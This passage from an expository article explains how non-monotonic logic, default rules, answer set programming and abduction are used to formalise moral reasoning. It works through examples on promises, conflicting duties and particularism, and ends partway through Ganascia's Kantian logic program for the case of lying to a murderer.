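# Non-monotonic and abductive reasoning in machine ethics: expressive power and limits

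## Non-monotonic logic, abduction and logic programs

Machine ethics tries to build computer programs that take moral considerations into account when they choose or judge an action. One approach writes moral rules in a formal logic and uses a solver, a general-purpose program for working out consequences, to derive a verdict. This is difficult because most moral rules have exceptions and because the judgement of an act often depends on what else the person could have done. Researchers have therefore borrowed two kinds of reasoning from the theory of artificial intelligence. In non-monotonic reasoning, a new fact can remove an earlier conclusion. Abductive reasoning starts from an observation or a goal and looks for assumptions that would explain the observation or achieve the goal.

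The computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia used non-monotonic logic in *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics* (2007) to compare what Aristotle, Immanuel Kant and Benjamin Constant would have a person do when a murderer asks where a friend is hiding. Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya used abduction, in programs that treat the available actions as assumptions. Both approaches use a few formal tools, and one example involving a promise and an emergency can illustrate most of them.

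### How a new fact removes a conclusion

In classical logic, if a sentence φ follows from a set of premises Σ, then φ also follows from Σ together with any further premises Σ′. Logicians call this property monotony, and mathematics depends on it because a theorem must stay proved whatever is proved later. Everyday inference lacks this property. In a stock example, also used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), most people who are told only that Tweety is a bird infer that Tweety flies. When they then learn that Tweety is a penguin, they take the inference back, although none of the original information has been withdrawn.

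Promises raise the same problem as the Tweety example. Suppose a programmer writes the classical rule "if you promised, you must keep the promise" and adds the fact that Ann promised. The duty follows, and it still follows after the programmer adds that there is an emergency. Adding a second rule, "in an emergency you need not keep it", makes the premises contradictory, and classical logic derives every sentence from contradictory premises. The programmer could avoid the contradiction by instead writing "if you promised and have no excuse, you must keep the promise". But then the duty doesn't follow until someone proves that Ann has no excuse, and such a proof is unlikely because the list of possible excuses is open-ended. The programmer needs a rule that applies unless something blocks it, usually called a default or defeasible rule.

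*A Logic for Default Reasoning* (Reiter 1979, a technical report published as a journal article in 1980) gives defaults a precise form and treats their conclusions as beliefs that later observations may overturn. A default has the form (γ : θ) / τ, which means that one may conclude τ when the prerequisite γ is known and nothing shows the justification θ to be false. Ann's duty becomes (promised : no excuse) / keep. Antoniou writes the presumption of innocence in the same notation: if X is accused, and it is consistent to suppose X innocent, one concludes that X is innocent. Reiter's logic collects the results in an extension, a set containing only the premises, everything that follows from them classically, and the conclusion of every default that applies. The definition is circular because whether a default applies depends on the finished extension, so one has to guess a set and then check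 that it satisfies the definition.

### Rules, facts, constraints and the two negations

Answer set programming, or ASP, works on the same principle in a plainer language, one that solvers can run. In the standard notation a rule has a head on the left of an arrow and a body on the right:

```
keep ← promised, not excused.
```

This reads: conclude that the promise is to be kept if there was a promise and there is no sign of an excuse. A rule with an empty body, such as `promised.`, is a fact. A rule with an empty head is an integrity constraint:

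```
← keep, miss_meeting.
```

It discards every solution in which the promise stands and the person misses the meeting. Rules may also contain variables, as in `keep(X) ← promised(X), not excused(X)`, which is shorthand for all the rules one gets by replacing the variable with a name. In their tutorial *Answer Set Programming*, Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner (2009) turn each rule into one of Reiter's defaults and state the theorem that the program's answer sets correspond exactly to the consistent extensions of the resulting default theory.

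In these rules, `not` is negation as failure. `not excused` holds when the program cannot derive `excused`, without any proof that there is no excuse. The same idea is familiar from databases. A travel agent who finds no direct flight from Oshkosh to Minsk in the timetable tells the client that there is none, assuming the timetable is complete.

That assumption can be dangerous. Eiter and colleagues repeat an example from John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, about an agent at a railway crossing. Two rules seem to express the instruction "cross if no train approaches":

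```
walk ← at_crossing, not train_approaches.
walk ← at_crossing, ¬train_approaches.
```

Under the first rule, which uses negation as failure, the agent walks whenever it has failed to notice a train. Under the second, which uses classical negation (¬, also called strong negation), it walks only if it can establish that no train is coming. Classical negation requires the program to derive that a statement is false. Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, added it to logic programs because the older language had no direct way to handle incomplete information. With both kinds of negation, a statement can be true, false or unknown. A program that derives both a statement and its classical negation has no answer set.

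The choice of negation in a moral rule depends on which mistake is worse. At the crossing, missing information is poor evidence of safety and an error can kill, so the rule should use `¬`. For promises, `not` is usually better, because with `¬excused` in the rule, Ann would have no duty until somebody had ruled out every excuse. A rule can also use both negations. Eiter and colleagues write "birds fly by default" as `flies(X) ← bird(X), not ¬flies(X)`, and the presumption of innocence can be written the same way, as `innocent(X) ← accused(X), not ¬innocent(X)`.

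### Computing an answer set: the promise and the emergency

Here is the whole program for Ann's promise.

```
promised.
keep ← promised, not excused.
excused ← emergency.
```

*The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming* (Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz, 1988) defines what follows from a program that contains `not`. The procedure starts with a guess, a set M of statements that might be the true ones, and uses it to simplify the program. It first deletes every rule whose body contains `not a` for some a in M, since on this guess the rule cannot apply. It then removes all conditions that begin with `not` from the remaining rules, since on this guess they hold. The resulting program, called the reduct, contains no negation as failure, so its consequences are easy to compute by starting from the facts and applying the rules until nothing new appears. These consequences form the least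 model of the reduct. M is an answer set, or stable model, of the original program if and only if it is identical to this least model.

The set M = {promised, keep} does not contain `excused`, so we retain the second rule but delete `not excused` from it, which leaves `keep ← promised`. This rule and the fact `promised` give `keep`. The third rule does not apply because nothing yields `emergency`. The least model is therefore {promised, keep}, which equals M, so M is an answer set and Ann must keep her promise.

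If we add only the fact `emergency.`, the old guess expands to {promised, emergency, keep}. Its reduct still contains `keep ← promised`, but the third rule now also produces `excused`, so the least model is larger than the guess and the guess fails. The guess {promised, emergency, excused} contains `excused`, so its reduct omits the second rule. The remaining rules produce exactly the three atoms in the guess, which confirms it. The table lists these cases and the other serious candidates.

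| Facts given | Guess M | Second rule in the reduct | Least model | Answer set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| promised | {promised} | keep ← promised | {promised, keep} | no |
| promised | {promised, keep} | keep ← promised | {promised, keep} | yes |
| promised | {promised, excused} | deleted | {promised} | no |
| promised | {promised, keep, excused} | deleted | {promised} | no |
| promised, emergency | {promised, emergency, keep} | keep ← promised | {promised, emergency, keep, excused} | no |
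| promised, emergency | {promised, emergency, excused} | deleted | {promised, emergency, excused} | yes |

`keep` follows from the smaller program but not from the larger one, which violates monotony. The larger program does not entail `¬keep` either. The duty is just no longer derivable, and a programmer who wants to derive Ann's release from the promise has to add a rule such as `¬keep ← excused`.

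The set in the third row of the table, {promised, excused}, satisfies all three rules, and no proper subset of it does. It would therefore qualify under Ganascia's description of an answer set as a minimal set that satisfies every rule. It fails the reduct test, however, because nothing in the program supplies an excuse. Gelfond and Lifschitz proved that every stable set is minimal in this sense, but not every minimal set is stable. The difference matters in a moral program because the looser definition would accept a set in which Ann is excused without a reason.

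### Several answer sets, or none

The promise program has one answer set whether or not there is an emergency. Other programs have two. Suppose Ann has promised to see both Ben and Carla at noon and can manage only one:

```
see_ben ← not see_carla.
see_carla ← not see_ben.
```

If the guess is {see_ben}, the second rule disappears, the first becomes a bare fact, and the guess is confirmed. By symmetry, {see_carla} is confirmed too. The empty set fails because both rules then fire, and the set containing both meetings fails because both rules then disappear.

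A program with no answer set can be as short as a single rule:

```
p ← not p.
```

If p is absent from the guess, the rule produces it, but if p is present, the rule is deleted and nothing supports p. In 1988 Gelfond and Lifschitz considered both sorts of program outside the scope of their semantics, which they meant to pick out a single correct model. Both later proved useful. In ASP, as it took shape at the end of the 1990s, each answer set is one solution to a problem, so a program with two answer sets represents a problem with two solutions. The self-defeating rule can be used to express constraints. Eiter and colleagues show that an integrity constraint is equivalent to a rule of the form `falsity ← not falsity, ...`, where the dots stand for the forbidden conditions. The rule eliminates any candidate in which those conditions hold.

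Constraints can therefore leave a program with no answer sets. If the café where Ben waits has closed, the constraint `← see_ben` leaves only the visit to Carla. If a second constraint rules out Carla, no answer set remains. In a moral program, this may mean that every available course of action breaks some inviolable rule, or only that the programmer has made a mistake. The solver's output is the same in both cases.

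When a program has several answer sets, its consequences can be defined in two ways. A credulous (or brave) consequence holds in at least one answer set, and a sceptical (or cautious) consequence holds in all of them. For Ann, `see_ben` and `see_carla` are both credulous consequences, and neither is a sceptical one. Credulous consequences can be incompatible with each other, as they are here, since Ann can meet Ben or Carla but not both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, credulous reasoning is most useful in practical matters, where one first surveys the options and then chooses among them on grounds outside the logic. Sceptical reasoning suits someone who wants only conclusions that are beyond dispute.

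Even sceptical conclusions can surprise. Add two rules, so that Ann leaves home if she sees Ben and leaves home if she sees Carla. `leave_home` now holds in both answer sets and is a sceptical consequence, though the two routes to it contradict each other. The literature calls this a floating conclusion. The philosopher John Horty accepts such conclusions where drawing them is worth a good deal compared with the cost of an occasional mistake, and advises against them as that cost rises. A second surprise concerns conclusions put to further use. One would expect that writing down something already derived, as an additional fact, would leave the other conclusions alone. Logicians call this expectation cautious monotony, and sceptical reasoning over answer sets does not meet it. Eiter and colleagues give a program of four rules:

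```
b ← not c.
c ← not b.
a ← not a.
a ← b.
```

Its single answer set is {a, b}, because the third rule eliminates any candidate in which nothing else supports a. If a is added as a fact, the third rule no longer eliminates any candidates, so {a, c} becomes a second answer set and b is no longer a sceptical consequence. A program that stores its verdicts and later reads them back as facts may therefore reach different verdicts, unless the programmer has kept negation out of loops of this kind.

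### Abduction

Abduction starts from a desired conclusion and looks for assumptions that would yield it, whereas the programs so far derive conclusions from given facts. An abductive problem consists of a logic program P, a set A of abducibles (statements that one may assume without deriving them), a set of integrity constraints and a goal statement G. A solution is a set Δ of assumptions drawn from A that, when added to P, makes G derivable without violating any of the constraints. Most definitions also require that no smaller part of Δ would suffice. When P and Δ together have several answer sets, one must also specify whether G has to hold in at least one of them or in all, as in the earlier choice between credulous and sceptical reasoning.

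The familiar use of abduction is to explain an observation. The streets are wet, and one asks why:

```
wet_streets ← rain.
wet_streets ← street_cleaning.
wet_roofs ← rain.
```

If `rain` and `street_cleaning` are the abducibles and `wet_streets` is the observation, either abducible alone is a solution. If we then observe that the roofs are dry, we add the constraint `← wet_roofs`, which rules out `rain` and leaves `street_cleaning`. Abduction is therefore also non-monotonic, since a new observation can overturn a previously acceptable explanation. Ben, waiting in vain at the café, may similarly infer from Ann's absence that she had an emergency, and from the emergency that she has an excuse.

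The other use of abduction is to select an action. Here G is a goal that does not hold yet, and the abducibles are the agent's possible actions. Suppose Ann has promised to be at a meeting and her neighbour needs to get to a clinic. Ann can drive her neighbour there and miss the meeting, or send for a taxi.

```
promised.
keep ← promised, not excused.
excused ← emergency.
at_clinic ← drive.
at_clinic ← taxi.
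miss_meeting ← drive.
← keep, miss_meeting.
```

The abducibles are `drive` and `taxi`, and the goal is `at_clinic`. The goal cannot be reached without an assumption. Assuming `drive` reaches it, but Ann has no excuse, so `keep` and `miss_meeting` both hold, which violates the constraint. Assuming `taxi` reaches the goal without violating the constraint, so {taxi} is the only solution. If the program also includes the fact that the neighbour's case is an emergency, `keep` no longer holds and {drive} becomes a solution too.

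Abduction covers both the wet streets and the trip to the clinic, although many introductions equate it with "inference to the best explanation", which fits only the first. The formal conditions are the same in both cases, but the assumptions differ in kind. An explanation is a claim about how things already are, and it can be false, whereas `drive` is something Ann may make true, so its probability is irrelevant. This difference also determines what belongs among the abducibles. If a programmer carelessly adds `emergency` to the list, {drive, emergency} becomes a solution even when nothing is wrong with the neighbour, because the program can simply assume the emergency that justifies driving. This solution also passes the minimality test, since neither assumption succeeds without the other.

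An ASP solver can do this search directly. For each abducible, the programmer writes a pair of rules like those for Ben and Carla, here `drive ← not no_drive` and `no_drive ← not drive`, so the answer sets cover every combination of actions. The constraint `← not at_clinic` then removes the combinations that don't achieve the goal.

### Ranking several solutions

In the emergency, Ann has two minimal solutions, {drive} and {taxi}, and the definition of abduction favours neither. To choose between them, the programmer has to attach a preference, either to finished solutions or to the rules that produce them.

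The first method gives each solution a cost. Lecture slides from TU Dresden illustrate it with a computer configuration in which the buyer wants a large hard disk and a low price. Each disk carries two numbers, and each number has a priority level. Price stands at level 2 and capacity at level 1, so the solver minimises price first and looks at capacity only to break ties. The same notation serves for the clinic, if driving takes 10 minutes and the taxi 30:

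```
#minimize { 10@2 : drive, 30@2 : taxi, 1@1 : miss_meeting }.
```

Time is at the higher level, so Ann drives, and the missed meeting does not count. If the two levels are swapped, the missed meeting counts first and she calls the taxi. Nothing in the logic determines which ordering to use.

The second method ranks the rules. Its best-known principle is specificity. When two defaults conflict, the one with the more specific condition wins, so "penguins don't fly" overrides "birds fly". Law has other principles, such as ranking higher laws above lower ones and later laws above earlier ones. *On the Comparison of Theories* (Poole, 1985) combines specificity with explanation. It treats defaults as possible hypotheses that explain a result, and when two explanations lead to different answers, it prefers the more specific one.

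A ranking of rules doesn't always settle the outcome, though. Suppose a guard has three instructions, from weakest to strongest: on workdays, wear the uniform; on workdays, carry no whistle; when in uniform, carry a whistle. One procedure always applies the strongest rule whose condition already holds. On a workday, the guard is not yet in uniform, so the procedure applies the second instruction first, which forbids the whistle, and then the first, which puts the guard in uniform. The condition of the third and strongest instruction now holds, but the guard can't follow it because the whistle is already forbidden. Gerhard Brewka and Thomas Eiter argued against this procedure and held that the guard should wear the uniform and carry the whistle. Horty reached the same answer by reading such rules as conditional commands. James Delgrande and Torsten Schaub considered the rules themselves incoherent.

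## Why moral rules are modelled as rules with exceptions

Moral principles sometimes conflict, and a person facing such a conflict usually still has to act and has nobody to ask which principle to drop. People nevertheless reach definite judgements in these cases. In classical logic, conflicting principles produce a contradiction, from which every conclusion follows. The case for programming ethics in a non-monotonic logic is that a defeasible logic can hold the same principles and still yield a verdict.

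### Duties that conflict

The classic source for the claim that moral principles conflict is W. D. Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930). Ross listed several basic duties: to keep promises, make up for wrongs one has done, return kindnesses, distribute happiness according to merit, help others, improve oneself and avoid doing harm. He called them prima facie duties. Keeping a promise, for example, is a prima facie duty because an act of that kind would be one's actual duty if nothing else of moral importance counted against it. Ross admitted that the phrase is misleading, because it suggests something that only appears to be a duty at first sight. He meant a real moral consideration that others can outweigh.

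In Ross's best-known example, someone has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise. Ross had no doubt that one should break it. The two prima facie duties conflict, but the person has only one actual duty, which is to prevent the accident. Ross offered no general ranking of duties that would settle such conflicts. He thought people must weigh the duties afresh in each case, and that in hard cases they reach only a probable opinion. So the second step of the argument, that people reach definite judgements, holds for many conflicts but not all.

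A utilitarian would reject the first step, since utilitarianism has only one basic principle, to do the most good, and treats the rest as rules of thumb. Ross objected with a case in which keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else. If only the amount of good mattered, one would have to break the promise, and Ross thought it obvious that one should not. Readers who agree have a reason to accept more than one basic duty. Most of what follows is unnecessary without that assumption, since a program that maximises a single quantity has no conflicting principles to reconcile.

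### How standard deontic logic collapses

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Its standard system grew out of work that Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951. This system adds an operator O, read as "it ought to be that", to classical logic. Its principles include aggregation, by which O(p) and O(q) together imply O(p ∧ q), and the consistency axiom, by which no one ought to bring about a contradiction.

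Let p stand for "Ann goes to the meeting". Ann has promised to go, which gives O(p). On the way she comes upon a road accident, where nobody else can help. If she helps she will miss the meeting, which gives O(¬p). Five lines then suffice:

```
1. O(p)             from the promise
2. O(¬p)            from the accident
3. O(p ∧ ¬p)        from 1 and 2, by aggregation
4. ¬O(p ∧ ¬p)       consistency axiom
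5. q                from 3 and 4, for any sentence q
```

Since q can be any sentence, the logic also proves that Ann ought to steal the victim's wallet. The semantics leads to the same result. O(p) is true when p holds in every ideal world, meaning every world in which people do everything they ought to. No world can contain both p and ¬p, so Ann's two obligations leave no ideal world, but the consistency axiom requires at least one.

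A programmer could easily overlook the problem because the two principles, `promised → O(p)` and `accident → O(¬p)`, are consistent with each other. They lead to a contradiction only when the facts satisfy both conditions, so a program could pass every test that doesn't combine a promise with an accident.

Giving up the consistency axiom doesn't help much. Standard deontic logic also has an inheritance rule, which makes anything that follows logically from something obligatory obligatory too. Everything follows from p ∧ ¬p, so line 3 alone makes everything obligatory. That leaves aggregation as the assumption to question.

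### Van Fraassen's oughts and Horty's defaults

In 1973 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a logic in which moral conflicts are possible. He started from a set of imperatives and asked which of them each possible outcome fulfils. On his definition, A ought to be the case if some outcome with A fulfils a set of imperatives that no outcome without A fulfils in full. Suppose Ann has made clashing promises to see Ben and to see Carla. Only outcomes in which she sees Ben fulfil the imperative to keep her promise to him, so she ought to see him. By the same reasoning, she ought to see Carla. But she sees both in no possible outcome, so it doesn't follow that she ought to see both.

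The definition blocks the derivation at line 3, but van Fraassen saw that abolishing aggregation would also block inferences worth keeping. From "honour your father or your mother" and "do not honour your mother", one should be able to conclude that one ought to honour one's father, which requires combining the two imperatives. His definition allows this inference, since any outcome that fulfils both imperatives must include honouring the father. But he could not give a proof system that allowed the useful combinations and blocked the harmful ones.

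In 1994 Horty linked van Fraassen's oughts to non-monotonic logic. He turned each imperative B into one of Reiter's defaults, with no prerequisite and with B as both justification and conclusion, so that one concludes B whenever that is consistent. He then proved that van Fraassen's oughts are exactly the statements that belong to at least one extension of the resulting theory. Obligations can be combined only when they hold in the same extension, so Ann's obligations to see Ben and to see Carla can't be, because she sees Ben in one extension and Carla in another.

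This is a credulous reading of "ought". On a sceptical reading, Ann ought to see Ben or Carla, but she has no obligation to see either one in particular.

The result also exposes a gap in the four-step argument. On van Fraassen's definition, adding an imperative never removes an ought, because imperatives that could be fulfilled together before the addition can still be fulfilled together after it. His logic allows conflicting oughts, but in this respect it is as monotonic as classical logic. Conflict alone is therefore a reason only to restrict aggregation, and a modal logic without that principle would be enough. The reason for withdrawing conclusions comes from the second step, the observation that people reach definite judgements. When Ann learns of the accident, a stronger duty overrides her duty to go to the meeting, and the logic must be able to withdraw the conclusion that she ought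 to go.

Ganascia also chose answer set programming because he wanted one language for two kinds of ethical system: those that define permissions and prohibitions clearly, and those that judge acts by their consequences. He considers deontic logics well suited to the first kind but not the second.

### Outweighed reasons and excluded reasons

Horty later built a general theory of reasons on the same foundation, first in an article, *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), and then in a book with the same title (2012). A fact counts as a reason because a default leads from it to a conclusion. That Ann promised is a reason for going to the meeting, and that someone is injured is a reason for helping:

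```
δ1: promised → meet
δ2: injured → help
facts: promised, injured, ¬(meet ∧ help)
```

Horty defines a scenario as a set of defaults on which the agent might act. Relative to a scenario, a default is triggered if its condition follows from the facts together with the scenario's conclusions. It is conflicted if those same statements imply the opposite of its conclusion. It is defeated if a stronger triggered default supports an incompatible conclusion. A default binds when it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. An acceptable scenario contains exactly the defaults that bind in it (a further technical condition rules out circular support). The table gives the results for Ann, first with no priority and then with δ2 ranked above δ1.

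| Scenario | Binding defaults, no priority | Acceptable? | Binding defaults, δ2 stronger | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | δ1, δ2 | no | δ2 | no |
| δ1 | δ1 | yes | none | no |
| δ2 | δ2 | yes | δ2 | yes |
| δ1, δ2 | none | no | none | no |

If neither default has priority, Ann can consistently conclude either that she should go to the meeting or that she should help. If the default for helping has priority, the scenario that contains only δ1 fails, because the stronger default is triggered and defeats δ1. The only remaining scenario supports helping. δ1 is still triggered, though, so the promise remains a reason to go, as Ross thought it should.

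A reason can also stop counting without being outweighed. Suppose there is no accident, but Ann is tired and would like to stay at home. This gives her a weak default, `δ0: tired → stay_home`, which an ordinary promise defeats. Now suppose that somebody extorted the promise by a threat. The threat disqualifies the promise as a reason for going to the meeting, rather than giving Ann a competing reason to stay away. Horty calls this exclusion and represents it with a default whose conclusion removes another default from consideration. Once the threat excludes δ1, δ1 is no longer triggered and can't defeat δ0, so even Ann's weak reason to stay at home prevails.

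The earlier program for Ann's promise blurs this distinction. Its rule `keep ← promised, not excused` stops applying in an emergency, just as it would if somebody had extorted the promise. The resulting answer set contains no overridden duty. The verdict about what to do may well be right, but the program can't explain why Ann should telephone afterwards to apologise.

In the simplest version, the programmer lists the priorities. Horty also lets them follow from further defaults, by giving each default a name and allowing conclusions such as "δ1 outranks δ2". Ann might then have a default that puts the promise above helping when the injury is slight. Lawyers argue this way when a newer state law conflicts with an older federal one and they need a further principle to decide whether the later law or the higher law prevails. This brings the formal theory closer to Ross, who denied that any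 fixed ranking of duties exists, although somebody still has to write the defaults about priorities.

In a review of Horty's *Reasons as Defaults*, Thomason (2012) warns that a reasoner who refuses to use weak defaults may reach conclusions that a less sceptical reasoner would reject. A cautious programmer who leaves out every doubtful rule runs this risk. If the doubtful rule is the one that excuses Ann, leaving it out gives her a duty that she would not otherwise have.

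### When the more specific rule should lose

Specificity seems to give priorities between rules without moral judgement, because one can often tell from the rules alone which has the narrower condition. It works well in an example Horty took from etiquette. One ought not to eat with one's fingers, but if one is served asparagus, one ought to. Being served asparagus is a special case of being served food, so the second rule takes priority.

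Under a common moral rule, anyone who comes upon an injured person should stop and help. Under a delivery firm's handbook, a driver who comes upon an injured person while on a delivery should drive on and report it after the shift. The firm's rule is more specific because it covers only some of the cases that the moral rule covers. If specificity decides which rule takes priority, the driver should therefore follow the firm's rule and leave the injured person on the road.

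The principle works for asparagus because both rules belong to one code, and whoever made the narrower rule presumably meant it as an exception to the wider one. It works for penguins because knowing that a bird is a penguin gives better evidence about whether it flies. Neither reason applies to the firm's rule. The firm had no authority to create an exception to the duty to help, and whether a driver is on a delivery has little bearing on how badly the victim needs an ambulance. If the more specific rule always took priority, anyone could override a moral rule by writing a new one with the same condition and an added detail.

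Preferring the more specific rule gives no answer in most conflicts of the kind that interested Ross. Promises and accidents can occur independently, for example, so neither condition is a special case of the other. This preference can also lead us to treat a remedy as an exception. "If you break the promise, apologise" has a narrower condition than "keep the promise", but it doesn't permit anyone to break promises.

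Ganascia reads Benjamin Constant, in his dispute with Kant about lying, as holding that one should apply the most specific and most appropriate principle in each situation. The most specific principle and the most appropriate one can differ, as in the case of the delivery driver. If "appropriate" adds nothing to "specific", the firm's rule takes precedence. Otherwise, the programmer needs a standard of appropriateness, which comparing the rules' conditions won't provide.

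### The particularist objection

So far the difficulty has been to find and rank the right rules, but the philosopher Jonathan Dancy doubts that such rules exist. He starts from holism about reasons, the claim that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. If Ann has borrowed a book from Ben, that is normally a reason to return it to him. But if she then learns that Ben stole it from the library, Dancy thinks she has no reason at all to return it to him. People's enjoyment of an event is usually a reason to hold it, but the pleasure of spectators at a public execution makes the execution worse. Dancy concludes that morality doesn't depend on general principles, a position called particularism.

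The objection matters to programmers because a program is a finite text. In *Particular Reasons*, Berker (2007) describes particularists as denying that one can state in finite terms either when a feature gives rise to a reason or how the reasons in a given situation combine. If they are right on either point, no list of moral rules will be complete, however many exceptions it contains.

Horty replies that holism alone does not establish particularism, because general rules can make reasons depend on context in the way Dancy describes. Suppose one default rule runs from borrowing a book to returning it to the lender, and a second excludes the first if the book was stolen. Ordinarily, borrowing a book from Ben is a reason to return it to him. If the book was stolen, borrowing it is no reason at all to return it to him, which is a stronger result than that reason being outweighed by another.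 The same two rules therefore produce different reasons in the two cases.

This defeats one argument for particularism, but it doesn't show that anyone could write down all the rules. A particularist can accept the account of the stolen book and add that Ben may have taken the book to save it from a censor, or that the library may since have given it to him. Each addition may require a new excluder, and the logic doesn't guarantee that the list of excluders will end. Thomason describes Horty's position as more moderate than Dancy's.

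Particularists have also tried to use the idea of defaults. Their view that any feature can be a reason in a suitable context seems to make pain no more morally important than the colour of somebody's shoelaces. Some of them answer that certain features are default reasons, which count unless something in the situation undermines them. McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, object that most ways of distinguishing default reasons from other reasons are either implausible or too weak to restore the difference in importance between pain and shoelace colour. They attribute this problem to the particularists' very liberal view of what can be a reason.

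Väyrynen (2004), in *Particularism and Default Reasons*, argues that if default reasons rest on expectations about what is normal, "normal" can't mean "frequent". How often something undermines a reason depends on what the world happens to be like, which no theory of reasons should try to settle. On this account, a promise could remain a default reason in a country where gangs extort most promises. Since default reasons then imply nothing definite about how often they fail, Väyrynen concludes that they can't uniquely support particularism and that believers in general principles may use them too.

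That result is narrower than Ganascia's citation of the paper suggests. He names Väyrynen among those who think that ethical rules are default rules, but the paper's stated aim is mainly negative. Ganascia also hopes that default rules can overcome the opposition between particularism and belief in general principles, because they let one keep a general ban on lying and still recommend a particular lie. Default rules do allow for that lie, but they don't settle whether a finite set of such rules could cover cases that nobody has thought of yet, and particularists and their opponents still disagree about that.

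### Two answer sets as a dilemma

Sometimes no priority seems right. If Ann's promises to Ben and Carla are equally serious, the program has two answer sets, one for each visit. This captures one aspect of a moral dilemma, since each choice has consistent support and nothing in her principles favours either. Many philosophers have argued that no such conflict remains once one has taken everything into account. Horty replies to their arguments at length in his book, and Thomason finds his replies convincing. Thomason thinks that both the credulous reading, which admits such conflicts, and the sceptical reading, which doesn't, are viable. He also thinks the formal work helped the debate. By modelling the philosopher David Brink's account of moral conflict, Horty found cases in which it gives the wrong conclusions, and Thomason doubts that anyone could have seen this without a formal comparison.

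A program can also have two answer sets without representing a moral dilemma. The choice may be trivial, as between tea and coffee, or the programmer may have forgotten to include a preference. When Ganascia wrote a program for the case of lying to a murderer to protect a friend, the speaker lied in half of the answer sets and betrayed the friend in the other half, until he added a line preferring the lie to the murder. Few people would call that case a dilemma. The number of answer sets depends on what the rules leave undecided, and a person has to judge whether the remaining choice is tragic, trivial or the result of an incomplete program.

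A bare choice between answer sets also loses the duty that Ann fails to perform. If she sees Ben, the answer set contains `see_ben` and nothing about Carla, although Carla waited for her and deserves an apology. Ross thought that someone who rightly breaks a promise should still feel some compunction and make it up to the other person. The programmer can record this by separating the duty from the decision:

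```
duty(ben).
duty(carla).
see(ben) ← duty(ben), not see(carla).
see(carla) ← duty(carla), not see(ben).
apologise(X) ← duty(X), not see(X).
```

In one answer set, Ann now sees Ben and apologises to Carla, and in the other she sees Carla and apologises to Ben. Both duties appear in both sets. If Carla had extorted the promise from Ann, the programmer would have to remove `duty(carla)`, which would also remove the apology. The logic can express the remaining duty, but only if the programmer has decided in advance which reasons still apply after they are defeated.

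Wright (2018), in *Rightful Machines*, would not want a machine to contain dilemmas of this kind. Wright argues from Kant that builders should give machines legal duties, which the state may enforce, and not ethical ones. Ann's promise to see Ben for coffee would be excluded, since a promise binds legally only if it meets public tests such as offer, acceptance and consideration. Justice requires the enforceable duties to be consistent. When two collide, as they may for a self-driving car whose brakes have failed, Wright would revise the duties rather than accept that the car must violate one. Two answer sets would then indicate a defect in the law. Wright still proposes answer set programming, because adding an exception to a rule is one way to revise it. The proposal suits conflicts that legislators or courts have already considered, but a car that meets a new one has to act before any court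 can revise the rules.

An agent has to act even when a dilemma is real, and neither way of reading the answer sets determines what it should do. Thomason compares the alternatives to competing plans. A credulous reasoner may pick any of them, although some may be better than others. A sceptical reasoner keeps only what they all share, which may not be a coherent plan. For Ann, the shared part is the instruction to see Ben or Carla, which she can't carry out without deciding which of them to see.

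## Ganascia's logic programs for the ethics of lying

Suppose a murderer asks where your friend is hiding. Constant argued in *Des réactions politiques* that you may lie, because people owe the truth only to those who have a right to it, and a murderer looking for his victim has forfeited that right. Kant replied in 1797 that truthfulness allows no exceptions, and that a liar must answer for whatever follows. If you say that your friend has gone out, and he has in fact slipped out without your knowledge, the murderer may meet him in the street, and your lie will have helped to kill him. Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, explain that this argument rests on the idea that speakers control whether their statements are sincere, but not whether they are true.

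Ganascia moved the case to occupied France, where the Gestapo or the French militia asks about a friend hidden in the speaker's home. He ran his programs for Aristotle, Kant and Constant on the ASP solver smodels. In all three programs, the speaker can tell the truth or lie, and telling the truth leads to a murder.

### The Aristotelian program

Ganascia takes Aristotelian ethics to mean choosing the least unjust of the available actions. Slightly shortened, the rules for choosing are:

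```
act(A) ← answer(A), not unjust(A).
← act(A), act(B), A ≠ B.
answered ← act(A).
← not answered.
```

The speaker gives any answer that the program can't show to be unjust, and the two constraints ensure that there is exactly one. Whether an answer is just depends on how its worst consequence compares with that of some other action:

```
just(A)   ← worst(A, C), worst(B, D), worse(D, C), not unjust(A).
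unjust(A) ← worst(A, C), worst(B, D), worse(C, D), not just(A).
```

The remaining rules supply the consequences and the values:

```
consequence(A, A).
consequence(truth, murder).
worse(lie, X)    ← not better(lie, X).
worse(murder, X) ← not better(murder, X).
better(X, X).
```

Every action is one of its own consequences, so a lie counts as bad even if it has no others. The two `worse` rules make a lie and a murder each worse than anything else by default. The last line only prevents a thing from being worse than itself.

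The worst consequence of telling the truth is the murder, and the worst consequence of lying is the lie itself. The program derives neither `better(lie, murder)` nor `better(murder, lie)`, so it derives both `worse(lie, murder)` and `worse(murder, lie)`, which makes lying and murder each worse than the other. Both answers therefore meet the conditions for being just and for being unjust, and the solver can label each one just or unjust.

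| Truth | Lie | Resulting answer | Survives the constraints? |
|---|---|---|---|
| just | just | both | no |
| just | unjust | truth | yes |
| unjust | just | lie | yes |
| unjust | unjust | none | no |

This is why the answer sets divide evenly until Ganascia adds his preference, `better(lie, murder)`. The program then no longer derives `worse(lie, murder)`, so nothing is worse than murder. Telling the truth therefore can't be just, and lying is the only option left. He concedes that no general principle supports the added line, which the programmer has to write in.

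### The Kantian program

The second program is meant to do without such rankings. It drops `just`, `worse` and the other value words, and lets the speaker adopt any maxim that passes a formal test:

```
act(P, A) ← answer(A), maxim(P, A).
maxim(P, A) ← maxim(speaker, A).
maxim(speaker, A) or ¬maxim(speaker, A).
← maxim(speaker, truth), maxim(speaker, lie).
```

The second rule universalises: whatever maxim the speaker adopts, everybody adopts. The third lets the solver accept or reject each maxim, and the constraint forbids accepting both. Four more lines contain the test:

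```
untrust(P) ← maxim(P, lie).
trust(P) ← not untrust(P).
ideal_world ← not trust(P).
← not ideal_world.
```

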